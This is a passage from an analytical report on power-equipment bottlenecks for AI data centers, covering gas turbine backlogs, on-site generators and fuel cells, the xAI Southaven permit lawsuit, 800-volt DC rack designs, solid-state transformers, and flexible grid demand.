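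GE Vernova's behavior fits caution better. It raised its target as contracts accumulated and is funding the expansion with customers' money. It still profits from scarcity. Its power division, which lost $631 million in one quarter of 2018, had an operating margin before depreciation of 18.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The company may also be choosing a pace that keeps prices high without driving too many customers to Doosan, which would look much the same as caution from the outside.

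Strazik said supply and demand for heavy-duty turbines looked "very balanced" for the next six years, though he was less sure how many small turbines and engines other companies would add. Prices rose by more than 20% in a few months, which doesn't suggest a balanced market, so he may have meant that the planned expansions will be about enough to meet demand. Investors worry more about a glut than a shortage, and as a turbine executive he has good reason to reassure them.

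David Arcaro of Morgan Stanley asked on the same call whether orders might peak in 2026. Strazik answered that the total under contract would keep growing in 2027. That total can grow even if annual orders fall. With shipments of 20 GW a year, GE Vernova could sign 25 GW in 2027, less than half its 2026 pace, and still end the year with a bigger total.

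## Smaller and second-hand generators bought in place of large turbines

A developer who orders a heavy-duty turbine from GE Vernova in December 2026 may not get power from it until 2033. Many AI developers have therefore bought smaller turbines, piston engines, fuel cells and used machines, which usually arrive sooner but use more gas per unit of electricity. They install this equipment "behind the meter", on the customer's side of the utility's meter. In *Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas surveyed 59 American data centers that plan to generate their own power and found that only one planned to use heavy-duty turbines on site.

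### The alternatives

Aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from jet engines, can go from cold to full output in five to ten minutes, and crews can install one in two to four weeks. Small industrial turbines work the same way but are designed for use on the ground. They run cooler, which makes them cheaper to maintain but less efficient.

Piston engines burn gas in cylinders, as a car engine burns gasoline. They lose less efficiency than turbines when run at 50 to 80% of full output, but they need more frequent servicing. Fuel cells generate electricity without a flame, by passing oxygen ions through a ceramic layer to combine with hydrogen from natural gas. The process also releases water and carbon dioxide. Refurbished machines come from factories, canceled projects and old aircraft.

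Most of the costs and delivery times in the table come from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025).

| Machine | Unit size | Efficiency | Cost per kW | Delivery time | Nitrogen oxides per kWh | Yearly output of one maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30 to 60 MW | 38% (assumed) | $1,700 to $2,000 | 18 to 36 months | About 0.1 g with controls | Boom: 0.2 GW planned for 2027 |
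| Small industrial turbine | 5 to 50 MW | 36% (assumed) | $1,500 to $1,800 | 12 to 36 months | About 0.1 g with controls | Solar Turbines: 0.6 GW on average, 2020 to 2024 |
| Piston engine | 0.5 to 20 MW | 44% (assumed) | $1,700 to $2,000 | 15 to 24 months | About 0.1 g with controls | INNIO: 3.5 GW in 2025 |
| Fuel cell | 0.325 MW | 49 to 57% | $3,000 to $4,000 | Two to five months, according to Bloom | About 0.002 g | Bloom: 1 GW in 2026 |
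| Refurbished turbine | 45 to 50 MW | 33 to 38% (assumed) | Varies by machine | Under 12 months | Depends on the model | Depends on the supply of old machines |

*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) gives the 0.1 g figure as an illustration, and real plants vary widely. The fuel-cell figure is based on Oracle's planned plant in New Mexico running at full output all year. The turbine delivery times date from December 2025, and new orders will probably take longer.

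Buyers often take whatever generators are available. For Meta's 200 MW Socrates South plant in Ohio, the energy company Williams combined 15 small turbines of three models with 15 piston engines. Pandey and colleagues see this as a sign that Williams cared more about speed than about simple maintenance.

### Replacing a 400 MW turbine

It takes 160 engines of 2.5 MW to match a 400 MW turbine, or 14 turbines of 30 MW (400 ÷ 30 = 13.3).

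A site powered by small turbines needs less spare capacity. If it relies on one 400 MW turbine, it needs a second to keep running when the first fails, for a total of 800 MW. With 30 MW turbines, it can carry the same load with 14 and add one spare for failures and another for maintenance, for a total of 480 MW.

The engines need far more maintenance, though. If each needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, 160 engines will need about 700 services a year, or more than 13 a week.

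The extra fuel is also expensive. A plant that produces 400 MW all year generates about 3.5 billion kWh. Since one kWh equals 3,412 British thermal units (BTU), its fuel bill is:

yearly fuel bill = kWh generated × (3,412 ÷ efficiency) × gas price per BTU

The next table assumes a gas price of $4 per million BTU.

| Plant | Efficiency | Yearly fuel bill | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty, combined cycle | 60% | $80 million | None |
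| Fuel cells | 52% | $92 million | $12 million |
| Piston engines | 44% | $109 million | $29 million |
| Heavy-duty, no steam turbine | 42% (assumed) | $114 million | $34 million |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 38% | $126 million | $46 million |
| Small industrial turbines | 36% | $133 million | $53 million |

Most of the large turbine's advantage comes from adding a steam turbine. Without one, it burns slightly more gas than the piston engines.

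A utility that ran aeroderivatives for 30 years would spend almost $1.4 billion more on gas, or about $46 million a year. For an AI developer with a 400 MW data center, that annual cost equals only about four days of revenue. Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI data center earns $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year, so 400 MW would bring in at least $4 billion.

In October 2025, GE Vernova's Scott Strazik expected some aeroderivative turbines to run almost constantly for about five years, then serve as backup once heavy-duty turbines took over (S&P Global, 2025). A developer who follows this plan pays the aeroderivatives' higher fuel costs for only a few years.

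### xAI's turbines around Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, made this approach famous. In June 2024 it began bringing trailer-mounted gas engines to its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and the first computers were running by early September. It also rented 16 MW turbines, which let it avoid the wait for new ones. According to Thomas, Colossus and the newer Colossus 2 had 1,498 MW of operating turbines by mid-2026.

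The power plant for Colossus 2 is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the state's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that its turbines needed no air permit. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months. xAI started with 18 turbines that summer and had 57 by June 2026, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

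Neighbors began complaining about noise in November 2025 and later filed a class action. The civil rights group NAACP sued separately in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act. It counted at least 27 turbines, with a total capacity of at least 495 MW, and alleged that they could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year. That is nearly seven times the 250 tons at which a plant of this type normally needs a full federal review.

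Later filings seem to allege much more pollution. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives more than 5,000 tons a year. If emissions had grown only in proportion to the number of turbines, 57 turbines would emit about 3,600 tons a year, so the higher estimate is probably also based on larger or dirtier machines. All these figures are for turbines running at full output all year, so actual emissions could be much lower.

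The main legal question is whether a turbine on a trailer counts as mobile. The NAACP argued that a machine that weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long does not, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026). xAI replied that it had relied on the state's position. The Justice Department and Mississippi's governor also asked the court to dismiss the case, and the governor cited "vital state and national interests".

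The court rejected the Justice Department's request on October 19, 2026, and xAI's motion on October 30. Judge Debra Brown accepted that the regulator had told xAI its position, but held that the court did not have to follow that position and that the plant was not a mobile source. The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but doesn't shut the plant down.

xAI also has a state permit for a permanent plant. Hardiman (2026), in *Mississippi regulators approve xAI turbines in Southaven*, dates the approval to March 10, and Holbrook and colleagues say it covers 41 turbines with a total of 1.2 GW. The regulator later set dates for retiring the temporary turbines but let some stay past their original deadline, according to Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*.

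Other developers will find it hard to do the same. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable or temporary turbines need permits, according to SELC's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by lawyers for the NAACP. Pandey and colleagues say an air permit can take a year or more even in fast-moving states such as Texas. A rented turbine that arrives in three months may therefore sit idle for nine more months while the developer waits for a permit.

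### Bloom Energy's fuel cells

Bloom Energy makes nearly all the fuel cells that data-center developers have ordered. Holbrook and colleagues count 3.8 GW of orders for Bloom and only 0.03 GW for its nearest rival. Oracle's agreement with Bloom covers up to 2.8 GW, and the cloud company Nebius signed a ten-year deal for 328 MW in May 2026. In October 2025 the investment firm Brookfield said it would spend $5 billion to install Bloom's fuel cells at AI data centers.

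The main attractions are speed and clean air. Bloom's chief executive, KR Sridhar, said the company supplied power to an Oracle site in Utah less than two months after announcing the project. For Nebius, local planning approval took three months and first power was ready two months later, according to 董's Chinese report on Bloom's third-quarter results, *晚一季度交电，客户损失上百亿美元！”AI缺电焦虑引爆业绩，“储能妖股”Bloom Energy Q3营收狂飙138%*. That first power may be only a small part of the 328 MW.

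Bloom's systems need an air permit in some places, although Sridhar also said they don't need one. A 72.9 MW installation for Amazon in Hilliard, Ohio, needed a permit, and the city appealed it. In Texas, a proposed 560 MW plant got a standard permit in less than four weeks for a $900 fee. Fuel cells do seem to make permits easier to get.

The developers of Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico first applied to build two turbine plants, each with a limit on nitrogen oxides just below 250 tons a year. After 7,155 public comments, they withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to 2.45 GW of Bloom fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons. In August, the state's Supreme Court suspended the new permit proceeding. The gas pipeline was also late, and Holbrook and colleagues expected the first gas in April or May 2027 at the earliest, and full power in mid-2028.

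Nobody has run fuel cells on this scale. At the end of 2025, the largest plants of this type produced tens of megawatts. Fuel cells also need supercapacitors, which store small amounts of energy, to follow sudden changes in the computers' demand. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Jupiter would need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation has 58 MW.

Bloom's product sales in the third quarter of 2026 were about $1.07 billion, which would pay for roughly 270 to 360 MW at $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt. Bloom probably delivered more than that, because those prices include installation, but some of it went to customers other than data centers.

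### Jet engines, old and new

ProEnergy, an American company, rebuilds engines from old Boeing 747s as 50 MW power turbines, which avoids some of the wait for new turbine blades. The developer Crusoe plans to use 13 of these turbines at a Texas campus for Google. Thomas found permits for 1,050 MW of ProEnergy machines in total.

Engines from retired military aircraft could in theory supply much more power. The EIA estimated that those at an Air Force storage site in Arizona could generate up to 40 GW. But they have been out of use for more than a decade on average, and nobody knows how many still work.

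Fermi America, a Texas developer, bought three used gas turbines totaling 135 MW from an industrial site in New Jersey. It also bought six Siemens turbines, still in their crates, that the original buyer had ordered for another project. Deals like these depend on someone else's project closing or failing, so they can't meet the whole industry's demand.

In December 2025 Crusoe ordered 29 turbines from Boom Supersonic, a company that is developing a supersonic airliner and had never sold a power turbine. The turbines total 1.21 GW and cost $1.25 billion, or about $1,030 per kilowatt before shipping, installation and other equipment. Boom plans to make 200 MW in 2027, which is about five turbines, and 1 GW in 2028. Crusoe will therefore wait until 2028 for most of its order even if Boom keeps to its schedule. Boom was still testing the engine when it took the order, so a delay is quite likely.

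Crusoe's earlier purchase from GE Vernova is better evidence of how fast aeroderivative turbines can arrive. Crusoe ordered ten in December 2024, and by January 2026, about 13 months later, it had finished a 360 MW plant at Abilene with five of them and five small industrial turbines. However, it placed the order before the biggest rush of orders.

### Announced and operating capacity

Very little of the planned capacity is running. Thomas gives these figures for mid-2026:

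| Status | Projects | Capacity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW | 60% |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW | 36% |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW | 1.2% |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW | 2.2% |

xAI's two sites account for three-quarters of the operating capacity. Abilene has another 360 MW, and a Vantage data center in Virginia has 132 MW.

By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75 GW of binding equipment orders for behind-the-meter AI power, including some large turbines. That is more than twice the capacity Thomas lists as permitted, under construction or operating. Part of the gap exists because many orders are recent, with about 20 GW placed in the second quarter alone. But some buyers have paid deposits on turbines without having a data center to put them in.

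A permit can also make a project look larger than it is. The air permit application for the Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas covers 5,230 MW of generators, but the campus's known gas contract can supply only enough fuel for about 750 MW.

Thomas expects 2.8 to 3.2 GW to be operating by the end of 2026, and 5 to 13 GW a year later. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) forecasts more than 40 GW by 2028. Even if 13 GW is operating at the end of 2027, reaching 40 GW would require developers to add 27 GW in 2028, about nine times the total Thomas expects at the end of 2026.

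### New backlogs

Demand for these substitutes has created new queues. Holbrook and colleagues report that turbine makers quickly sold out and that the first open slots are now after 2030. They don't separate small turbines from large ones, so some aeroderivatives may still be available sooner. Buyers also resell their slots. In one public deal, a slot sold for 16% above the original contract price, or 46% above it with other costs included.

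Small industrial turbines are a bottleneck. Thomas found permits for 2.7 GW of machines from Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary. That is more than four years of the company's output at its average rate from 2020 to 2024. Caterpillar plans to make two and a half times as many turbines in 2030 as in 2024, but it also sells them to oil and gas companies.

As turbines sold out, orders moved to piston engines. These run much cooler than turbines, so they need fewer of the rare alloys and single-crystal parts that limit turbine production. But one campus, Frontier in Texas, needs 620 engines from the Austrian maker INNIO, totaling 2.58 GW, or about nine months of the company's 2025 production.

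Engine makers are expanding quickly. INNIO plans to grow from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030, and Caterpillar's latest investment should add 15 GW a year. Together, these expansions would add about 21.5 GW of yearly capacity, slightly more than GE Vernova's planned gas turbine output for 2027, though some of it will go to buyers other than data centers. As of late 2025, Finland's Wärtsilä had promised only modest growth because it wanted to see whether data-center demand would last.

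Bloom planned to double its production capacity to 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. Its 3.8 GW of data-center orders would still take almost two years to fill at that rate. The company's capital spending so far in 2026 is four times its total for 2025, and it expects expansion costs to reduce its 2027 profit margin.

More generators may not be enough, because each plant also needs switchgear, controls and often transformers. An off-grid campus can avoid the wait for 345 kV transformers if its generators feed medium-voltage cables directly. But it then needs more medium-voltage switchgear, which data centers already buy in large amounts. Holbrook and colleagues think this equipment is increasingly the constraint on such projects.

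## Data-center designs that need less scarce equipment

Developers can also redesign the data center to need fewer transformers, switchgear cabinets and generators. The biggest change under way is from alternating to direct current inside the building. This mostly reduces the need for smaller transformers, so a campus on a 345 kV line still needs its substation transformers. Some owners could install less backup equipment for computers that can tolerate an outage, or use less power when the grid is short of power.

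### Why racks need a higher voltage

About ten years ago Google pushed for a move from 12 to 48 volts of direct current inside racks, the cabinets that hold servers, and racks grew from 10 kW to 100 kW, according to StorageReview's *Inside Google's Plan to Deliver 1MW Racks and Cool Them Too*. The next goal is 1 MW per rack. In *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 paper from the chip designer NVIDIA, Huntington and Tu explain that the copper cables linking AI chips work only over short distances. More chips therefore have to fit in the same small space to work as one machine.

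Current is power divided by voltage (*I* = *P* ÷ *V*), so a 1 MW rack would draw about 18,500 amperes at 54 volts, the level in NVIDIA's present racks, and 1,250 amperes at 800 volts. Heat loss grows with the square of the current, so the same copper bar would lose about 220 times as much power as heat at 54 volts.

NVIDIA's latest racks can take up to 330 kW at 54 volts, a current of about 6,100 amperes, and a liquid-cooled version should reach 570 kW. The next generation will take 800 volts directly. NVIDIA wants the higher voltage mainly to fit more chips in a rack, and any saving on scarce transformers is a side effect.

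### From alternating to direct current

*Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026) describes a conventional layout that converts power between alternating and direct current three times, twice in the UPS and once in the rack. Each conversion wastes some power, and NVIDIA says the whole chain can be less than 90% efficient.

The Open Compute Project, through which companies share hardware designs, has worked on a simpler power chain. In its Mount Diablo project, Microsoft and Meta moved the power equipment out of the server rack into a separate cabinet, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft and Meta reveal open AI rack design*. Google then joined them in writing a specification called Diablo 400. The cabinet converts alternating current to direct current at either 800 volts or ±400 volts, according to AAP's *Realizing the Open Data Center Ecosystem Vision*.

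In a ±400-volt system, one conductor is 400 volts above ground and the other 400 volts below, so the difference between them is 800 volts and the current is the same as in NVIDIA's design. Google chose this level partly because electric-car makers already buy parts for it. The change improves efficiency by about 3%, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft, Google, and Meta have borrowed EV tech*.

In 2025 NVIDIA announced a design that would convert 13.8 kV alternating current directly to 800 volts of direct current at the edge of the data center. It said the same conductor could carry 85% more power than at 415 volts of alternating current, and that a site would need 45% less copper. These figures describe the same saving, because carrying the same power would take about 54% as much copper (1 ÷ 1.85).

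The 2026 plan from Huntington and Tu is more gradual:

| Design | Conversions between medium voltage and the server rack | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Transformer to 480 V AC, usually a UPS, then 54 V DC in the rack | In use |
| Power rack | Transformer to 480 V AC, then 800 V DC in a neighboring cabinet | Production from the third quarter of 2026 |
| Power center | Transformer to 480 V AC, then 800 V DC at the end of each row | Third quarter of 2027 at the earliest |
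| Power block | Transformer and rectifier in one outdoor unit, then 800 V DC | In development |
| Direct conversion | Solid-state transformer from 34.5 kV AC to 800 V DC | Toward 2029 |

The power rack doesn't eliminate any transformers. With today's servers it adds a conversion, because the server rack has to lower 800 volts to 54. But it can replace a central UPS, since one version includes batteries that supply 80 kW for a minute. The power block still contains an ordinary transformer, which only direct conversion eliminates.

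StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture from Concept to Production* lists switchgear among the equipment that direct conversion eliminates. That must mean mostly low-voltage switchgear, because the site still needs breakers to disconnect a faulty unit from its 34.5 kV cable. It also still needs substation transformers and high-voltage breakers. The new designs also require direct-current breakers, connectors and busways (enclosed metal bars that carry power along a row of racks). McKinsey's *The shift to 800-volt DC at data centers* warns that these breakers and connectors, along with direct-current insulation, could become bottlenecks.

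### How a solid-state transformer works

An ordinary transformer is large because the grid's current changes direction slowly, at 60 cycles a second in the United States. The size of its core depends on that frequency:

core area = voltage ÷ (4.44 × frequency × number of turns × peak magnetic field)

A solid-state transformer raises the frequency of the grid's alternating current before lowering its voltage. One set of semiconductor switches converts the current to direct current, and a second set converts it back to alternating current that reverses direction thousands of times a second. A small transformer then lowers the voltage, and a final set of switches produces 800 volts of direct current.

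At 20,000 cycles a second, the formula gives a core with 1/333 of the area. The real saving is smaller, because fast-changing fields waste more energy, so designers have to use weaker ones. The insulation also takes up about as much room as before. These small cores are usually made of special alloys or ferrite, a magnetic ceramic, so they don't need scarce grain-oriented steel.

Commonly used switches can't withstand full grid voltage, so designers connect many modules in series on the grid side and in parallel on the direct-current side. One 1 MW design for a 13.2 kV supply has six modules on each of the three phases, so each module handles 56 kW. The voltage on each phase peaks at about 10,800 volts, or 1,800 volts per module.

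At 34.5 kV, each phase would need 16 of the same modules, for a total of 48. Each module may also need insulation for the full grid voltage, not just its own share (Song, Kong and colleagues, *From Grid to Chip*, 2026). These requirements help explain why most commercial models accept only about 15 kV, even though many large AI sites distribute power at 34.5 kV.

### Efficiency and cost

In August 2026, a 1 MW solid-state transformer ran on a live utility line at a laboratory in Massachusetts. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, supervised the test. The unit lost about 2% of its power as heat, compared with 4% for a conventional transformer and rectifier. NC State's power-electronics center, FREEDM, built it for charging electric vehicles, with funding from the New York Power Authority (FREEDM, 2026).

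EPRI supervised the test, which makes the 2% figure more credible than a manufacturer's own. But the test was short and covered only one prototype, so it can't show how often such units would fail over ten years of constant use. *Sequential Operating Simulation of Solid State Transformer-Driven Next-Generation 800 VDC Data Center* (2026) notes that long tests with realistic loads are still limited.

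To deliver 1,000 MW of direct current, a campus would draw about 1,042 MW with conventional equipment and 1,020 MW with solid-state transformers. Using 21 MW less would save about $11 million a year at $60 per megawatt-hour. If the campus can't get more power from the grid, it could use the 21 MW to run more computers, which would bring in over $200 million a year by Pandey and colleagues' revenue estimate. Its developer could then afford to pay much more for solid-state transformers than for ordinary ones.

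There is little public information on what solid-state transformers cost. Huntington and Tu write that NVIDIA and its partners still have work to do, including a full comparison of cost and reliability.

### Faults and failures

Direct current is harder to switch off safely than alternating current because it never passes through zero, so the arc in an opening breaker can keep burning. The current in a short circuit can also rise fast. In wiring with an inductance of 10 microhenries, 800 volts can add 80 amperes every microsecond until resistance or the power source limits the current.

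A conventional breaker may take 20 milliseconds to clear such a fault, while a semiconductor breaker can clear it in less than one. Huntington and Tu still expect the first systems to use conventional breakers, because semiconductor ones need certification, lower prices and more suppliers. NVIDIA had also not chosen a grounding method and was comparing four. To protect technicians, it has adopted a feature from car chargers that cuts power to a cable before anyone can unplug it.

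A solid-state transformer is more fragile than the equipment it replaces. An ordinary transformer can carry many times its normal current while a breaker opens, but the semiconductors in a solid-state transformer may fail well before the breaker has opened. The device therefore has to detect and limit faults on its own. Lee and colleagues add that a lightning surge can overstress the insulation inside even when the protection at the terminals seems adequate.

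The more modules a unit has, the more likely it is that at least one will fail. If each module has a 1% chance of failing in a year, a 48-module unit has a 38% chance of losing at least one in that time. Designers can add spare modules to keep the unit running, but the spares cost money and take up space.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Solid State Transformers* (2026) rates the technology nine out of nine for readiness. Lee and colleagues think it has to become more reliable before it can fully replace ordinary transformers. Their view fits data centers better, since most solid-state transformers for data centers were still prototypes or early commercial models in 2026.

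### Who is making them?

Heron Power raised $140 million in February 2026 and expects to start production in California in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The factory is planned to make up to 10,000 units a year, according to Heron Power's *Built for the grid ahead*. If each unit replaced one 3 MVA transformer, a year of full output would be enough for 28 campuses of 1,000 MW.

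Other companies are working at a smaller scale. According to Data Center Richness, Amperesand aimed to install 30 MW for customers in 2026, which would be about 3% of one such campus. Enphase was building prototypes in October and expected to demonstrate them in November, according to EconoTimes' *Enphase Adds 900 V GaN Switches to AI Data Center Transformer Builds* (2026). Electronic Design's *Novel Solid-State Transformer Supports 800-V DC Power in AI Data Centers* describes a 250 kW solid-state transformer, built by the chip maker Navitas and the Swiss university EPFL, that takes in only 3.3 kV.

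NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft have published version 0.3 of a common specification. If manufacturers follow it, a developer facing a long wait from one manufacturer could switch to another more easily.

### Which transformers can they replace?

On the 1,000 MW campus, solid-state transformers that accept 34.5 kV could replace all 351 distribution transformers but not the five substation transformers. At 345 kV, each phase would need 157 of the modules used in the 13.2 kV design, all insulated for the full voltage. Long-distance direct-current lines use semiconductors at such voltages, but their converter stations fill large halls and still contain big conventional transformers.

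Better efficiency wouldn't eliminate the need for any of the substation transformers either. If all of the campus's power passed through solid-state units that cut its draw to about 979 MW and kept voltage and current perfectly in step, the campus would need 979 MVA of transformer capacity instead of 1,053. It would still need four 300 MVA transformers and a spare.

Solid-state transformers wouldn't help most large campuses open sooner, because they replace distribution transformers, which arrive in less than a year, while a 345 kV transformer takes two and a half years or more. Other buyers of distribution transformers would benefit a little from the shorter queue.

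A campus that generates its own power could benefit more. If its turbines produce electricity at 13.8 kV, solid-state transformers could feed the racks without a conventional transformer. Fuel cells already produce direct current, so they would need only a converter to reach 800 volts. But the developer would have to find enough turbines or fuel cells, which also have long waiting lists.

Manufacturers of solid-state transformers could also run short of parts. Many designs use silicon carbide switches, which electric-car makers also buy. In 2021 a chip shortage delayed switchgear and UPS units that were otherwise complete, and a solid-state transformer contains far more power semiconductors than either.

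### Batteries in place of diesel generators

NVIDIA's 800-volt design includes large batteries where the site connects to the grid. They smooth out changes in the computers' power demand and carry the load while backup generators start, so the design doesn't eliminate generators.

To replace backup generators, batteries would have to last through the whole outage. A 100 MW hall needs 400 MWh for four hours. If batteries cost $200 per kilowatt-hour, that is $80 million, compared with $70 million for 35 diesel generators at $2 million each. Covering a full day would take 2,400 MWh and cost $480 million.

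Batteries are therefore a realistic substitute for generators where long outages are rare or the owner can accept stopping work after a few hours. Large generators take about two years to arrive, so an owner might pay the extra $10 million for batteries if they came sooner. Batteries can also supply the data hall when the grid is short of power, which emissions limits often prevent diesel generators from doing. The owner then has to keep enough charge in the batteries for an outage.

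### Less backup for training halls

Training an AI model can take months, and operators regularly save their progress at checkpoints. After a power failure, they restart from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since then. A hall that answers users' questions can't do this, because its customers expect an immediate reply. Song and colleagues report that interruptible work, such as training with checkpoints, is worth less than a tenth as much per unit of electricity as work with a guaranteed response.

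Suppose a 100 MW training hall has no generators and suffers four two-hour outages a year. If it saves its work every hour, each outage erases half an hour of work on average. With another hour to restart, the hall loses about three and a half hours per outage, or 14 hours a year. At annual revenue of $10 million per megawatt, the lost time is worth $1.6 million. Financing $70 million of generators at 8% would cost $5.6 million a year, before maintenance. Going without generators would be cheaper unless the hall lost more than about 49 hours a year.

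The hall would still need a few minutes of battery power for cooling, storage and an orderly shutdown. It would also be harder to rent out for other work later, which lenders might object to. Cryptocurrency mines already run without generators, but their work is much easier to stop and restart than a training run across thousands of chips.

A less drastic choice is to share spare equipment. In NVIDIA's row-level design, four 1.6 MW power centers serve a 4.8 MW load, so any three can carry it. This requires 6.4 MW of equipment, compared with 9.6 MW for two complete systems. The larger power blocks would have one spare for every four. Alternating-current sites can also share spares, but sharing is simpler with direct current because the sources don't have to match each other's phase before connecting.

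### Standard sizes

NVIDIA and its partners have settled on 4.8 MW as the standard power block, and combine about four into a 20 MW unit that a developer can repeat across a campus. A 1,000 MW campus would need 209 blocks, plus 53 spares. Factories could assemble and test the blocks before the developer finishes choosing sites, and a block meant for a delayed project could go to another project.

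One version of the block, however, uses a phase-shifting transformer, which has several output windings so that the rectifiers draw a smoother current. Fewer companies probably make these than ordinary 2.5 or 3 MVA units, so a developer could end up replacing a fairly common transformer with one that is harder to find.

Standard ratings could save more equipment at the substation. Suppose an owner has three campuses of 1,000 MW, each with four 300 MVA transformers and a spare, or 15 in all. If all the transformers had the same voltages and fittings, the campuses could share one spare and the owner would need only 13. After a failure, the affected campus would be limited to 855 MW until the spare arrived by rail or trailer, which could take weeks. A training campus could probably manage this by slowing its chips.

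### Flexible demand

Before connecting a new customer, grid operators usually check whether the grid can supply it during the busiest hours of the year. A customer that agrees to use less power in those hours can sometimes connect without waiting for new lines, substations or power plants. According to Song and colleagues, grid work takes five to ten years, while building a data center takes 18 to 36 months.

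*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), a Duke University study, estimated that the American grid could take on 76 GW of new load, about 10% of its current peak, if the new customers occasionally reduced their use. Song and colleagues describe the required cut as 0.25% of peak demand, but that would be only 1.9 GW, far too little to make room for 76 GW. The figure makes sense as a share of the electricity the new customers would use in a year, which is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours or running at half power for 44.

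The estimate assumes that a grid able to meet today's peak demand can serve the new load whenever total demand is below that peak. If new gas plants would otherwise have supplied the 76 GW, avoiding them would save almost four years of GE Vernova's turbine production at 20 GW a year. The campuses would still need their own substation transformers, because they would draw full power for most of the year.

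There is some evidence that AI data centers can make such cuts. Song and colleagues describe a trial in which software slowed or moved less urgent jobs on a 130 kW cluster of AI chips. The cluster responded to sudden requests from the grid and to requests for longer cuts while keeping up its priority work. But 130 kW is less than one modern AI rack can draw, so the trial is weak evidence of how a 1,000 MW campus would behave. Google has also tested shifting work between times of day and between data centers.

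Lost computing time costs little compared with a delay. If a 1,000 MW campus earns $10 billion a year, losing 0.25% of its output costs $25 million. Leaving eight finished buildings idle costs about $48 million a week in capital alone, so a developer who could connect one week sooner would save more than the campus loses in its first year. Because thousands of chips work in step during a training run, stopping some can stall the whole run, but an operator can instead slow all the chips down or pause the run at a checkpoint.

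Customer-facing work is much less flexible than training and may grow faster. A data center devoted to such work could still draw less power from the grid by using batteries, sending jobs to another region or adjusting its cooling, which can account for 10 to 20% of its power use.

Grid operators may doubt that a data center will cut its power use when asked, and a failure to do so on the hottest day of the year could cause blackouts. A "non-firm" connection partly addresses this concern by letting the operator order the cut. Song and colleagues list non-firm connections or similar agreements in Alberta, Ireland, Britain and the Netherlands, and optional programs in Texas and France. In January 2026, the grid operator PJM published a plan that would let large customers connect before it finished upgrading the grid for them.

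Local limits are a more serious objection to the 76 GW estimate, because spare capacity elsewhere in the country doesn't help a campus whose own substation is full. If the nearest substation can supply only 800 MW, a 1,000 MW campus would have to give up a fifth of its power all year, rather than for 22 hours. Several European grid operators now publish maps of spare capacity, which would help developers find better sites, but a developer who has already bought land near a full substation would still have to wait for a transformer.

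| Change | Equipment avoided | Equipment added | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power racks | Central UPS, in some designs | Power cabinets with 800 V cables | Production planned from the third quarter |
| Row-level power centers | Power racks | Large rectifiers, DC busways and breakers | Expected from late 2027 |
| Solid-state transformers | Distribution transformers and low-voltage AC switchgear | Semiconductor modules and DC breakers | 1 MW field test; 34.5 kV models expected toward 2029 |
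| Batteries for long backup | Diesel generators | Several hours of battery storage | Under consideration; NVIDIA's design keeps generators |
| Training without generators | Diesel generators | A few minutes of battery power | Already normal at some cryptocurrency mines |
| Standard substation transformers | Some spares | Storage and transport for a shared spare | Possible with existing equipment |
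| Flexible demand | Some power plants and grid upgrades | Scheduling software, sometimes batteries | 130 kW trial; non-firm connections in several countries |

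## Who gets scarce equipment: AI developers or utilities

AI developers can pay far more than utilities for the same turbine or transformer because opening late costs them much more. But data centers account for only about a fifth to a quarter of the gas turbine business at GE Vernova and Siemens Energy. Manufacturers consider factors other than price when they choose customers, and some of the biggest buyers are utilities that ordered early.

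### What a gigawatt of AI computing costs and earns

Estimates of the cost of building 1 GW of AI computing run from about $35 billion to $60 billion. The low estimate is from the research firm Bernstein, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein put each rack of NVIDIA's GB200 chips at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. NVIDIA estimated $50 billion to $60 billion per GW, but Bernstein thought the company was probably accounting for later chips. Abilene's eight buildings, at about $31 billion, fit Bernstein's estimate better.

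Infrastructure makes up about $15 billion of Bernstein's total. *EFLOPS MWs The economics behind data center growth* (2025), by the consulting firm CRA, gives $12 million per megawatt, or $12 billion per gigawatt, for a large data center, which is too low to include the chips. Specialist AI cloud companies build for roughly half the capital cost per megawatt of conventional cloud sites, according to *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (Loizeau, 2026).

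In December 2025, Pandey and colleagues estimated revenue at $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that a typical American site with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $8.5 billion a year, including a return for investors. Electricity accounts for only about $0.6 billion of that, at Epoch AI's assumed price and usage. The total depends much more on how long the computing equipment lasts. It would be about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasted only three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven.

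### The price of a six-month delay

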